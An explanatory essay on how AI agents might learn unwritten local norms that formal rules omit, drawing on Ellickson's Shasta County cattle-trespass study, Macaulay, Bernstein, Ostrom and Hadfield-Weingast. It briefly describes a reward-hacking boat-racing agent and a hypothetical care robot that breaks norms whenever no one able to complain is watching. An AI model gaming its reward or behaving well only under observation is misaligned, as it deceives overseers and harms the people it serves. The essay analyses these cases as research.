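# How AI agents could learn the unwritten local norms that formal rules omit

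## Written rules, unwritten norms and the gap between them

Social norms are the informal rules by which people in a group judge each other's conduct. *Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares them to a grammar because they separate acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct and nobody designed them. Most are not written in any statute, contract or staff manual, and people learn them from others who already follow them. AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf in settings where these norms apply. A developer can give such a system every written rule, but the unwritten ones are much harder to supply.

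*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI systems learn unfamiliar norms, describes a new employee's first day in a care home. In the common room, she has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. None of this is written down. She learns by watching colleagues and noticing frowns and corrections, and the others expect her to catch on fairly quickly. A care robot would face the same task. Even if its operator had loaded it with the staff handbook, including the procedures for medication, lifting and fire drills, the robot could follow every page and still roll in front of the television during the one programme that the residents watch together.

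The handbook is a collection of formal rules, which are written requirements such as a statute, a contract term, a company policy or an instruction to an AI system. A norm is a shared expectation about what people may or must do, which others uphold by how they react. A local practice is what members of a community actually do, whether or not a norm requires it. A sanction is any penalty, even a slight one, that someone imposes on another person for breaking a norm. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri lists responses that range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. She also allows that people may leave some norms unenforced, so a newcomer who looks only for sanctions will miss some norms.

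Some norms are unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write them down. The home could put the television rule on a notice, for example. Other norms are hard to write down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "implicit norm" for those that a community cannot put into a standard form of words, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner. People still agree, case by case, on who is standing too close.

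### What people do and what they think others should do

A newcomer can see what people do, but needs more evidence to tell whether a norm lies behind it. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) describes a hypothetical AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers. They use only dark feathers, and they carry far more arrows than they shoot. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A system that looked for the purpose behind each step would probably drop several of these steps as useless. But one man in the village makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. He is also the only man who does not socialise with the village. Such evidence tends to be patchy.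 Here, the mockery is evidence of norms about arrow length and feather colour, but it leaves open whether a norm requires smoking the feathers.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes empirical from normative expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms to the norm. A normative expectation is a belief that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to conform, and may sanction those who don't. On her account, a social norm requires both expectations and a preference to conform that depends on holding them. A convention, such as a shared signalling code, requires only the empirical expectation.

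Her test cases are brushing one's teeth and asking for a raise. People brush their teeth whatever they expect the neighbours to do, so the habit is widespread without being a norm. But an employee who expects her co-workers to go by seniority would not even ask for a salary in proportion to her education. In the care home, a new nurse who sees her colleagues take the back stairs has an empirical expectation, but she does not yet know whether anyone would mind if she took the lift.

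A norm can also be completely invisible in people's behaviour. When a norm forbids something, a newcomer mostly sees nothing happen, which is hard to interpret. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and claim a favour in return. An observer would have seen hardly any reciprocity among them, although a norm of reciprocity was the reason they worked at night. Private opinions are no more reliable as a guide, since most members of a group may dislike a norm but keep complying with it, each supposing that the others endorse it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

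Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested what happens when the two expectations conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another, and shifted players' expectations towards selfishness or fairness. When the two kinds of expectation conflicted, beliefs about what other dictators did predicted a player's choice, and beliefs about what other dictators thought right had no significant further effect. A group can therefore agree on what people ought to do and mostly not do it, because each member follows the others. The recipient in a dictator game cannot retaliate, so the result may carry over less well to a ward, where colleagues can, but it is still a reason not to infer norms from behaviour alone.

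### Four kinds of gap

Formal rules and local practice can come apart in four ways. The examples extend the imaginary care home.

| Gap | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No rule covers the matter | The handbook has no entry on who may change the television channel. |
| The rule is on the books but nobody enforces it | The handbook bans private phones on the ward, and everyone carries one. |
| Practice demands more than the rule | The handbook requires a knock before entering a room; staff also wait for an answer. |
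| Practice contradicts the rule | The handbook sets breakfast at seven; staff let late sleepers lie and rebuke anyone who wakes them. |

Unenforced rules and contradicted rules are easy to confuse because people openly break both, but only obeying a contradicted rule draws disapproval. Nobody minds if a nurse follows the phone rule and leaves her phone at home, but she is rebuked if she wakes a resident at seven because the handbook requires it. An agent that has only the handbook will therefore do no harm by following the phone rule but will cause trouble every morning by following the breakfast rule.

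Bicchieri describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many individuals condemn bribery, yet it is widespread and tolerated. An agent that learned from the law there would reach the opposite conclusion about bribery from one that learned from conduct, and it is not obvious that the agent with the better grasp of local practice would behave better. Ranchers in Shasta County, California, whom the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied, settle damage from stray cattle according to norms that differ from the law. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even with a numerical rule such as a speed limit, whether a driver has really violated it can depend on how good the visibility was and whether children were nearby.

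### Why written rules stay incomplete

Lengthening the handbook does not close the gap between written rules and unwritten norms. Economists and legal scholars have studied why for decades under the heading of incomplete contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their analysis to AI.

The analysis starts from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A complete contract between the two would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Actual contracts are always incomplete, even when they look complete. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means the promise to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters fail to foresee some circumstances, and writing terms for all the others would cost more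 than it is worth. Some things that matter cannot go into a contract at all, because no court could verify them or no wording could define them precisely. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later or trusting a judge to fill it.

In AI, "agent" usually means a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. Designers often train agents with reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The reward function is incomplete in the same way as a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025)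 extends the argument to systems that produce text, where a complete contract would need a correct reward r(x, y) for every possible input x and output y. There are far too many possible outputs for anyone to cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even with careful engineering.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and common opinion supply the unwritten terms, and both parties rely on this when they agree to the deal. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot takes no account of it, because the reward function contains no term for vases. A person paid per box and told nothing about vases would walk around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or her good name, or feel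 ashamed. This literature calls courts and common opinion "classification institutions" because they settle for a group which actions count as acceptable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield change the story to show why adding a penalty for broken vases would fail. Perhaps the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, and nobody cares about the vase. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The right action depends on the community, so writing its values into the machine is, in their view, as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want designers to give the machine the worker's ability to predict what the people around her will sanction.

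Adding detail to formal rules can even do harm. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach to the test and put less effort into everything the school cannot measure, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car less courteous to other drivers, because courtesy is hard to score.

Outside norms are incomplete too. An essay on AI agents and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the example of an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer over old bills and wants that money before delivering the current order. The agent's instructions do not cover how soon it must pay, and the local norm may be unsettled. Norms also change, so the essay argues that an agent has to read them when it acts and cannot rely on a set that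 developers loaded beforehand.

### What language models already have

Part of the vase problem has become easier since 2018. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of human writing. Leibo and colleagues point out that a pretrained model already has much of the common sense that reward designers struggled to spell out. A cleaning robot that runs on such a model needs no special training to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, and it would very likely steer around the vase too.

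Pretraining covers only what people have written about, and nobody has written about the snack queue in a particular care home. An agent has to learn that during use. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's internal parameters, as training does, so anything the agent learns there has to be kept in the material it is currently processing or in notes it carries forward.

Li and colleagues compared how well models follow a norm they are told with how well they follow one they must infer. They placed models in simulated cafés and shops with arbitrary norms that no model could have seen in pretraining. When told the norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of trials. When it had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and the sanctions it saw, it did so in 44.0%.

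### Competence without compliance

An agent that has worked out a norm may still not follow it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance. Competence is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Compliance means following a community's norms even where a violation would go unpunished.

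An agent can be competent without being compliant, because competence, so defined, is skill at avoiding sanctions. A care robot with only that skill would leave the television alone while staff were in the room, but change the channel when the only person present was a resident who could not complain. Better predictions would not fix this, because they would help the robot find more occasions when no sanction was coming. The essay therefore measures the two properties differently. Competence is measured by how well the agent does for its principal after sanctions are subtracted. Compliance is measured by how many more sanctionable acts the agent commits than a member who follows the community's norms, whether or not anyone reacts. The model for compliance is Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose judgement leads a person to avoid deserving blame as well as receiving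 it.

The opposite case is an agent that would follow any norm it knew about but cannot find out what the norms are. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores look like a mild version of this. They do not establish compliance, because every violation in that simulation drew an immediate public sanction. A model that cared only about avoiding penalties would also have had reason to follow the norms. A test of compliance needs violations that the experimenters can see but the community cannot.

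## How Shasta County ranchers settled cattle trespass without the law

In Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley, cattle often stray, and the formal rule about who pays for the damage differs across a boundary within the county. The cattle, the grass and the people are much the same on both sides, so an investigator can check whether the rule affects what neighbours do. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, reported that it had almost no effect. He expanded the study into a book, *Order without Law*, in 1991.

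### Coase's farmer and rancher

Ellickson went to Shasta County to test an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. In 1960 Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose the cattle eat $150 worth of crops a year and a fence would cost $100 a year. The rancher will pay for the fence if the law makes him liable for the damage, and the farmer will pay for it if the law doesn't, because in both cases the fence costs less than the lost crops. The law therefore affects who pays for the fence but not whether it gets built.

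This result, the Coase theorem, assumes that transaction costs are zero, so the two men can learn the law, strike a bargain and enforce it without expense or effort. Coase knew that this was never true, but some of his followers thought such costs would be trivial between two neighbours. If so, real farmers and ranchers should behave much like his imaginary ones, looking up who had which rights, bargaining from there and acting on every violation.

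### Open range and closed range

Most of Shasta County is open range, where a cattle owner owes nothing when his animals wander onto a neighbour's unfenced land, even if he was careless. In closed range he is strictly liable, so he pays for the damage even if he was careful. Even in open range, an owner pays if the animals are goats or pigs, if he drove his cattle onto the land on purpose, or if they broke through a "lawful fence" around the victim's property. An old statute defines such a fence as three tight strands of barbed wire on posts no more than 16½ feet apart.

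Since 1945 the county's elected Board of Supervisors has had the power to close the range, one area at a time. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. In February 1982 it refused to close a neighboring 96 square miles around Oak Run. Ellickson concentrated on the southern edge of the Round Mountain closure, a straight line that crossed very different kinds of terrain and seemed more or less random.

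He did 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural lots that had attracted retirees and people from the cities. He also interviewed judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, county officials and others who dealt with stray cattle or disputes over them. He checked their accounts against court files and against aerial photographs from 1973 and 1980. A specialist who compared the photographs found no differences in land use that cast doubt on the interviews, although fences and single animals were too small to see.

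### What people knew of the law

Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range. He thought this share was unusually high because the fight over Oak Run had ended only months before. Eleven landowners told him what they had known when they bought their land, and only three of them had known its legal status.

Landowners worked with a simple version of the law, in which the animal's owner always pays for damage in closed range and never pays in open range. Few had heard of the exceptions. Nobody Ellickson met, lay or professional, had a complete working knowledge of the rules. The two best-informed people were the county's animal control officer and the state's brand inspector, neither of whom had legal training.

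Judges, lawyers and adjusters knew less than the landowners on two points. They thought a cattle owner in closed range was liable only if negligent, which is the usual rule in American accident law but not the rule for cattle. They also had little idea where the closed areas were. One adjuster believed the whole county was closed, and another thought "closed range" meant any place with fences. Adjusters almost entirely ignored the distinction between open and closed range when they settled claims.

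### What they did instead

Nearly everyone believed that an owner is responsible for his animals, in both open and closed range. One rancher compared free grazing on a neighbour's grass to sitting down uninvited to a dinner the neighbour's wife had cooked.

A second norm, that a good neighbour absorbs small losses, softens the first. A landowner who finds a stray cow telephones its owner, who takes the call as a favour because a valuable animal is loose. The owner fetches it promptly, apologises and thanks the caller. If the cow has mixed with the caller's herd, the two may agree to leave it there until the next round-up, which can be months away. The feed it eats may be worth $10 to $100, but the largest ranchers said they had never charged or been charged for it. Deer partly explain this tolerance. One rancher expected 30 to 40 in his hayfield every winter night, so a neighbour's cow made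 little difference. Most residents also expect their own animals to stray at some point.

Trespass losses do not always balance, and neighbours keep a rough mental account that also covers water, controlled burns, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department. A farmer who has lost grass to a rancher's cattle will not mind much if he owes the rancher something over water. According to the 1991 book, neighbours never billed each other for repairs to a shared fence. Each did what he thought right and trusted the other to do the same in time.

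People prefer repayment in kind. If a goat eats the neighbour's tomatoes, its owner should help replant them, because an offer of money would seem cold. One rancher, Kevin O'Hara (most of the names are pseudonyms), had to work hard to get a neighbour to accept money for a ruined corn crop worth less than $100. Decades earlier, other cattlemen had rebuked a man for paying trespass damages at all, because they feared it would set a precedent.

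What happened between Larry Brennan and Frank Ellis, the largest operator in the area, shows how these norms fit together. Brennan kept a few horses and had stacked six or seven tons of baled hay on unfenced land in open range. Ellis's cattle ate the hay, a loss Brennan estimated at $300 to $500. Brennan did not know it, but he had a strong legal claim because Ellis's men had deliberately moved the herd across other people's land. Ellis invited him to take some hay from his barn. Brennan declined, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the bales unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, which he thought would give him some influence over what Ellis did later.

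Only Brennan's own explanation shows that he minded losing the hay and that local norms did not excuse Ellis. Without it, an observer could easily have concluded the opposite. His strategy also depended on Ellis staying in the county and caring what he owed. Ellis left in May 1982, and the credit presumably became worthless.

### Four responses to a bad neighbour

Ellickson lists four responses to owners who let their animals stray and do not make up for it, in order of severity.

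The first is self-help, which starts with gossip. One resident spread word that a cattleman had been rude when he collected his strays, and got an apology. If gossip fails, a victim may drive the animals somewhere very inconvenient for their owner, as two people admitted doing. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. One rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a neighbour's bull. The official replied that he would have "deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

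Killing trespassing livestock is a crime in California. A court convicted a fruit grower in another county for shooting animals in his unfenced orchard without warning their owner. In Shasta County, local norms condoned this crime rather than just filling a gap in the law. Victims of repeated trespass felt justified in killing the animals, particularly after warning the owner, and some may not have known that it was illegal.

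The second response is to complain to county officials. Established ranchers avoid doing this, so most complaints come from ranchette owners. Officials find the animal's owner and ask him to collect it. They may threaten to impound the animal or prosecute him, but they are mostly bluffing. The animal control office impounded only one cow between 1980 and 1982. Cattlemen take complaints more seriously when they go to a county supervisor, because the supervisors can close the range.

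The third step is a claim for money, made without a lawyer. The two main insurers received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the county, typically for a horse that had trampled a homeowner's shrubs. An adjuster with twenty years' experience could not remember one from a rancher. The last step is a lawsuit, and in most years nobody in the county filed one over trespassing livestock. Ellickson found only two cases around Oak Run and Round Mountain in which a victim had consulted a lawyer.

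### Heinz v. Ellis

One of these cases went to court. Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved to a twenty-acre ranchette near Ellis's ranch in 1978 and kept a few animals behind a five-strand fence. In 1979 Ellis's cattle got through it three or four times. Heinz telephoned Ellis, as a good neighbour should. Ellis sent men who chased the cows until the animals were tired, then pushed them back through the fence, which nobody repaired. One snowy day Heinz found that Ellis's men had dropped hay for 200 cattle in his driveway.

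Heinz bought a shotgun, called the sheriff and, by Ellis's account, began to talk about dead cattle. The next time the herd broke in, he kept three animals for three months without telling Ellis. When Ellis asked for them back, Heinz wanted payment for their feed. Ellis promised to pay, took the cattle and then refused. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Eight days later Ellis sued him for more than $11,500, alleging that Heinz had shot two cows. They settled that December, and Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $300 in damages and $100 towards his legal fees.

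Heinz had the better legal case, because the cattle had broken through what was apparently a lawful fence, but he got little sympathy. Residents described the people in both lawyers' cases as "bad apples" or "odd ducks". Heinz also started a petition to close the range at Oak Run, which collected 42 signatures. Brennan, who had lost hay, drafted a counterpetition that collected 146.

Gossip did not work on Ellis. Ranchette owners reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he cared what other large ranchers thought, but he didn't. He did respond when the local supervisor threatened to change the law, telling him to fence three miles of road or face a closure. Ellis grudgingly put up the fence, then had it torn down when he left the county.

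### Why neighbours ignored the liability rule

Ellickson concluded that Coase had predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason. Closing the range did not change how neighbours fenced their land or settled trespasses. Coase's prediction assumed that neighbours could easily bargain around the rule, but Ellickson found that they ignored it because learning and enforcing the law was more trouble than the lost grass was worth. They also had an easier alternative, since neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades, over many different things, have plenty of chances to reward and punish each other. An AI agent that could recite the case law in seconds would make the law easier to learn, but it would not remove the neighbours' long acquaintance.

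The way these ranchers treated strangers fits this explanation. *Beastly Neighbors* (Yngvesson, 1993), an anthropologist's review of the book, points to two cattlemen brothers who repeatedly took motorists to small claims court for killing their livestock. A passing motorist has no account to balance with them and no local reputation to lose. Fear of liability to motorists also makes ranchers reluctant to let cattle roam in closed range, so closing the range does affect how they manage their herds. The finding that law had no effect therefore applies only to trespass between neighbours.

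The book also proposes a theory of which norms a group will develop. In the 1986 version, the norms among members of a group tend to maximise their total wealth, unless a specified "social imperfection" prevents it. The book refers to welfare instead of wealth and limits the claim to "close-knit" groups, where power is widely spread and members can easily learn how others behave. Shasta's norms look efficient in this sense. The person who can best control a cow is responsible for it, and nobody spends $200 on a dispute over $20 of grass. But the theory grew out of these observations, so they are not an independent test of it.

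### How well the account holds up

Ellickson acknowledged that his sample of 28 landowners was small and not random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or joined the political fights. They were probably older, richer and longer settled than their neighbours, and cooperative people were probably over-represented. He used no standard questionnaire, and he suspected that a few had improved their own part in events. These limitations could make the county seem more neighbourly than it was. The finding that people rarely sued is more secure, because court files and insurers supported it.

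It is harder to establish whether people refrained from suing out of neighbourliness. Yngvesson argues that many victims may have had no better option. Courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbours as "garbage" cases, and a small claim may not be worth the filing fee. Ellickson has a partial answer, since half of the landowners he quotes on their reasons for restraint owned property in closed range, where the law was firmly on their side. But they still stood to gain little from suing over some grass, and describing their restraint as a virtue flatters them. His evidence that gossip keeps people in line is also thin, since it consists mostly of what residents said about their own gossiping.

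Yngvesson also doubts that this was a close-knit group of equals. Ranchers had deeper roots and better connections to officials than ranchette owners did, and they largely decided who counted as a good neighbour. She reads the feud between Heinz and Ellis as part of a struggle over who would run the county, and she thinks the book dismisses it too easily as the work of two deviants. This matters for anyone learning the local norms, because the people best placed to explain them had an interest in preserving them.

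Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects that *Order without Law* defines law too narrowly. Neighbours ignored the rules on liability, but they relied on property law all the time, since it determined whose grass the cow was eating. This is a fair criticism of the book's title, but it barely weakens the theory, which assumes that a group starts with some secure basic rights, whether legal or not.

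In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, the historian Peter Karsten (1998) tested the account against diaries, letters and court records from British settlements in North America, Australia and New Zealand between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. The Shasta pattern fitted the mature settlements well. One Ontario farmer in the 1830s, for example, complained in his diary about his neighbours' animals but otherwise kept the peace.

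The wealth-maximising hypothesis fitted new frontier settlements less well. Neighbours there often shot each other's pigs, fought and sued at ruinous cost. In 1842 an Ontario farmer shot a man dead in a quarrel about cattle. But the hypothesis allows for trouble among people who barely know each other, so these cases show its limits more than they refute it.

Karsten found very little bargaining between settlers and indigenous peoples. In New Zealand, settlers fenced their crops and let their cattle roam, while Māori tied up their cattle or drove them elsewhere and left their crops open. Each side thought the other should fence. In 1852, when a settler named Bayley could not get his Māori neighbours to share the cost of a fence, he left his wheat unprotected. Their cattle ruined it, he injured some of the cattle, and the owners seized his household goods. Both sides had norms about straying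 animals, but they had no shared norm for deciding whose applied.

An economist could attribute all these failures to high transaction costs, but Karsten replies that the term explains very little when it covers language, values and ideas of fairness as well as lawyers' fees. His own evidence is also biased, because quarrels leave more traces in archives than stray cows returned without a dispute.

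Researchers have also used statistics to study how trespass law affects farm production. Vogel (1987), in *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others, to relate closed-range laws to farm production in California counties between 1850 and 1877. A law can affect production without affecting disputes, since it may persuade a farmer to plant wheat but never come up when a cow gets into the field. In a similar study of county fence laws in the American West, Huang found that crops were worth 8.5% more in counties that increased ranchers' liability. This is evidence against any general claim that trespass law is irrelevant. It is less of a problem for the Shasta findings, because harvested crops covered only one per cent of that county and most ranchers there already fenced their land.

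The wealth-maximising hypothesis has the weakest support. In *The Irrelevance of Law*, a sympathetic review in Reason, the economist David Friedman notes that the book does not explain where efficient norms come from. Nobody designed them, and competition between whole societies would be too slow to produce them. Friedman suggests that small groups adopt a useful norm, prosper and attract imitators. That could work only for norms that benefit their followers before everyone has adopted them. Nineteenth-century whalers, another of the book's examples, had good norms about who owned a harpooned whale but none to limit the catch, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction. A newcomer should therefore not assume that a norm serves the group just because the group has it.

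### What an agent with only the statute would get wrong

Suppose a Shasta County landowner has an AI agent handle all dealings over stray animals, and gives it the California code, the court decisions and the county's map of closed range. The agent would know the law better than anyone Ellickson interviewed, but it would offend the neighbours within weeks because it wouldn't know the local norms.

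| Event | What the agent would do | What neighbours expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The landowner's cows wander onto unfenced land in open range | Reply that the landowner owes nothing | Fetch them promptly, apologise and thank the caller |
| A neighbour's steer turns up in the landowner's closed-range pasture | Hold it as security, notify the state and bill for its feed | Tell the owner and feed it free until the next round-up |
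| A neighbour's cattle break through a lawful fence and eat some grass | Claim damages | Absorb the loss and remember it |
| The landowner's goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes | Send a cheque | Help to replant them |
| A boundary fence needs replacing | Order three strands of wire, the legal minimum | Use at least four, as ranchers there do |
| The same neighbour's cattle keep coming back | Hire a lawyer | Warn him and let others hear about it |

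Nothing in the middle or last column is illegal. In most of these cases, the law gives landowners a right that local norms discourage them from using, so an agent could follow the norm without breaking any rule, as long as it knew the norm existed.

An agent given only the statute would refuse to help someone shoot stray cattle. The neighbours would probably not mind the refusal, since their norms permit killing a stray after a warning but do not require it. An agent that had learned only from what people in Shasta County do might suggest shooting the animal as the usual next step.

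## How informal norms form and are enforced in other communities

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, found that manufacturers often didn't keep closely to the formal rules either, even though they had lawyers and printed contracts. They also had far more money at risk than Shasta County's ranchers, who had known each other for years and mostly quarrelled over small sums.

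### Manufacturers who cancel orders

Macaulay, a law professor, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn when businesses planned their deals in detail and when they used the law to enforce them. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

The gap between law and practice was widest over cancelled orders. By law, a buyer who cancels owes the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely, as long as they paid for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. One, whose firm made paper, said, "You can't ask a man to eat paper." A lawyer with many industrial clients had stopped calling cancellations breaches of contract because the clients did not think cancelling was wrong.

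Buyers and sellers often had no contract to breach. The buyer's order form had one set of terms on the back, the seller's acknowledgement had another, and clerks compared only the fronts. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years. In each sample, between 59.5% and 75% of orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the firm could not resell boxes printed with a customer's design.

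Two norms governed much of what contracts might have covered. Firms were expected to honour their commitments, and to make good products and stand behind them. When a delivery was late, the salesman had to face an angry customer and then put pressure on the production staff. Buyers could withhold payment or order elsewhere next time, and some sent suppliers' top managers a report card with grades down to F. Salesmen and purchasing agents, who had often dealt with each other for five to 25 years, also gossiped about bad suppliers.

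Firms rarely threatened to sue, because a threat could end a profitable relationship. They were more willing to go to court when the relationship was already over. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was a suit by a dealer whose franchise a manufacturer had terminated. Such a dealer had lost a lot of money and had no future orders to protect.

Macaulay called these findings tentative and warned that his sample could be biased. In a published comment, the sociologist William Evan thought Macaulay had given too little weight to differences in power. Some of Macaulay's evidence supports this. General Motors' suppliers mostly did business the way it wanted, and car makers drafted contracts that left their suppliers with few legal rights, if any. Some of the flexibility that looked like a shared norm may therefore have been something weaker firms had to accept.

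A newcomer who asked about these norms would also have heard different answers from different departments of the same company. Sales departments disliked contracts because they got in the way of a sale, while financial controllers liked them because they limited risk.

### Grain merchants and their two sets of norms

If businesses run on unwritten norms, it seems sensible for courts to find and apply them. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, directs courts to do roughly that. A judge can consider what the trade usually does, how the two parties behaved under earlier contracts, and how they have behaved under the one in dispute.

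Bernstein (1996), in *Merchant law in a merchant court*, argued that this approach misreads the behaviour. She studied the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. Its arbitrators know the grain business, so they should recognise its customs better than a judge would. Yet they give those customs less weight than courts do, and do not let them override a written contract or the association's trade rules.

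Bernstein explains this by distinguishing two sets of norms. Merchants follow relationship-preserving norms while they hope to keep dealing with each other, and they want a neutral third party to apply end-game norms once they no longer do. If a contract requires delivery by Friday and the buyer has accepted several loads on the following Monday without complaint, a court might conclude that Monday had become acceptable. But the buyer may have been doing the seller a favour while keeping the right to enforce the Friday deadline if the relationship broke down. If courts turn such favours into obligations, merchants have a reason to stop granting them.

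Defenders of the Code reply that customs matter widely in commerce, and that she has at most identified conditions in which the Code's approach does worse. The grain trade may well meet those conditions, because its private system has unusually strong sanctions. Members must agree to arbitration when they join. If a member refuses to take part or ignores an award, the association can report it in the newsletter and suspend or expel the member.

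An AI agent that learned from thousands of ordinary grain deliveries would learn the lenient norms but see almost no evidence of the strict ones. If it learned instead from the arbitration decisions, which the association has published since 1902, it would treat every late load as a dispute. To choose the right norms, it would have to know whether its principal still wanted the trading relationship.

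### Fishers who take turns

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote about shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. She similarly distinguished rules in use, which people actually follow, monitor and enforce, from rules on paper, which may be very different.

One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative then spent about a decade trying out ways to share them. Under the system they settled on, the fishers list everyone eligible and every named fishing spot each September. The spots are far enough apart that one net does not block the next. The fishers draw lots for starting positions. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day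 from then until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots.

Cheating is easy to detect, because anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will probably meet the fisher whose turn it is. The other fishers support the rightful user, since they will want the same support when they have a good spot. They settle the few violations in the local coffeehouse. The fishers enforce the list themselves, although the mayor and the police hold copies.

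Alanya's norm is unusual because its origin is known, and it came from bargaining and trial and error. The businessmen Macaulay studied could describe the custom of cancelling orders, but nobody had decided on it.

*Ostrom and the lawyers* (Rose, 2011) reviews how American legal scholars received Ostrom's book. Many welcomed its evidence that people can manage a shared resource without private ownership or a coercive government. But Rose also notes that members' entitlements in such communities are often too complex to sell to strangers without endangering the whole arrangement. Property that strangers trade tends to come in a few standard forms, so buyers don't need to investigate its history. Someone who bought a boat in Alanya, however, would still have to find out where it was supposed to be that morning, which is not written on a fishing licence.

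### Why bystanders punish

A fisher who defends his own spot has an obvious motive. It is harder to explain why people punish a wrong done to someone else. In 2012 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model that starts from this problem. It assumes that people are self-interested and that there are no police, and it works in four steps:

1. A classification institution, which may be nothing more than common opinion, sorts actions into acceptable and punishable.
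2. When someone does something punishable, members who were not harmed decide whether to join in punishing it. This is third-party punishment, and it costs the punisher something.
3. Each member joins in only if he expects enough others to do the same. One customer's boycott barely hurts a seller, but a boycott by most of them can ruin him.
4. Would-be offenders foresee this and mostly avoid punishable actions.

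The arrangement is stable when nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Most theories of norms begin by asking why people comply. In this model, people comply because they expect punishment, so the difficult part is getting them to punish the same things.

Traders have more reason to enforce a norm when they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose that joining a boycott costs a trader c, that a working norm is worth b to him each season, and that there is a probability p each season that the group will still be trading in the next. If the norm would collapse without him, joining is worthwhile when c is less than b × p/(1 − p). He should accept a cost of up to nine seasons' benefit if p is 0.9, but only one season's benefit if p is 0.5.

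Members must also agree on what deserves punishment. If half the customers boycott a seller for late deliveries and the other half boycott another for rudeness, neither boycott may be large enough to work. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that an institution can coordinate punishment only if its classifications of what is punishable are stable, clear, general and neutral, and if its reasoning does not depend on who is involved. Their model requires these features because few people will act on a ruling that they expect everyone else to ignore. Lawyers usually defend the same features as fair. Small groups can often manage with common opinion, but larger and more varied groups have more gaps and disagreements and need an identifiable body to resolve them.

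A norm in a large group will not collapse when one person fails to punish violations, so everyone would prefer to leave that burden to others. If they all do, nobody punishes. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Paying people to punish others can reduce cooperation. In the experiments of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, people cooperated less when a third party could profit from punishing them. Only a rule change that limited punishers to acting against unfair offers prevented this decline. This fits the model's emphasis on classification, since people have no reason to behave well if they might be punished anyway.

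### Turkana warriors and elders

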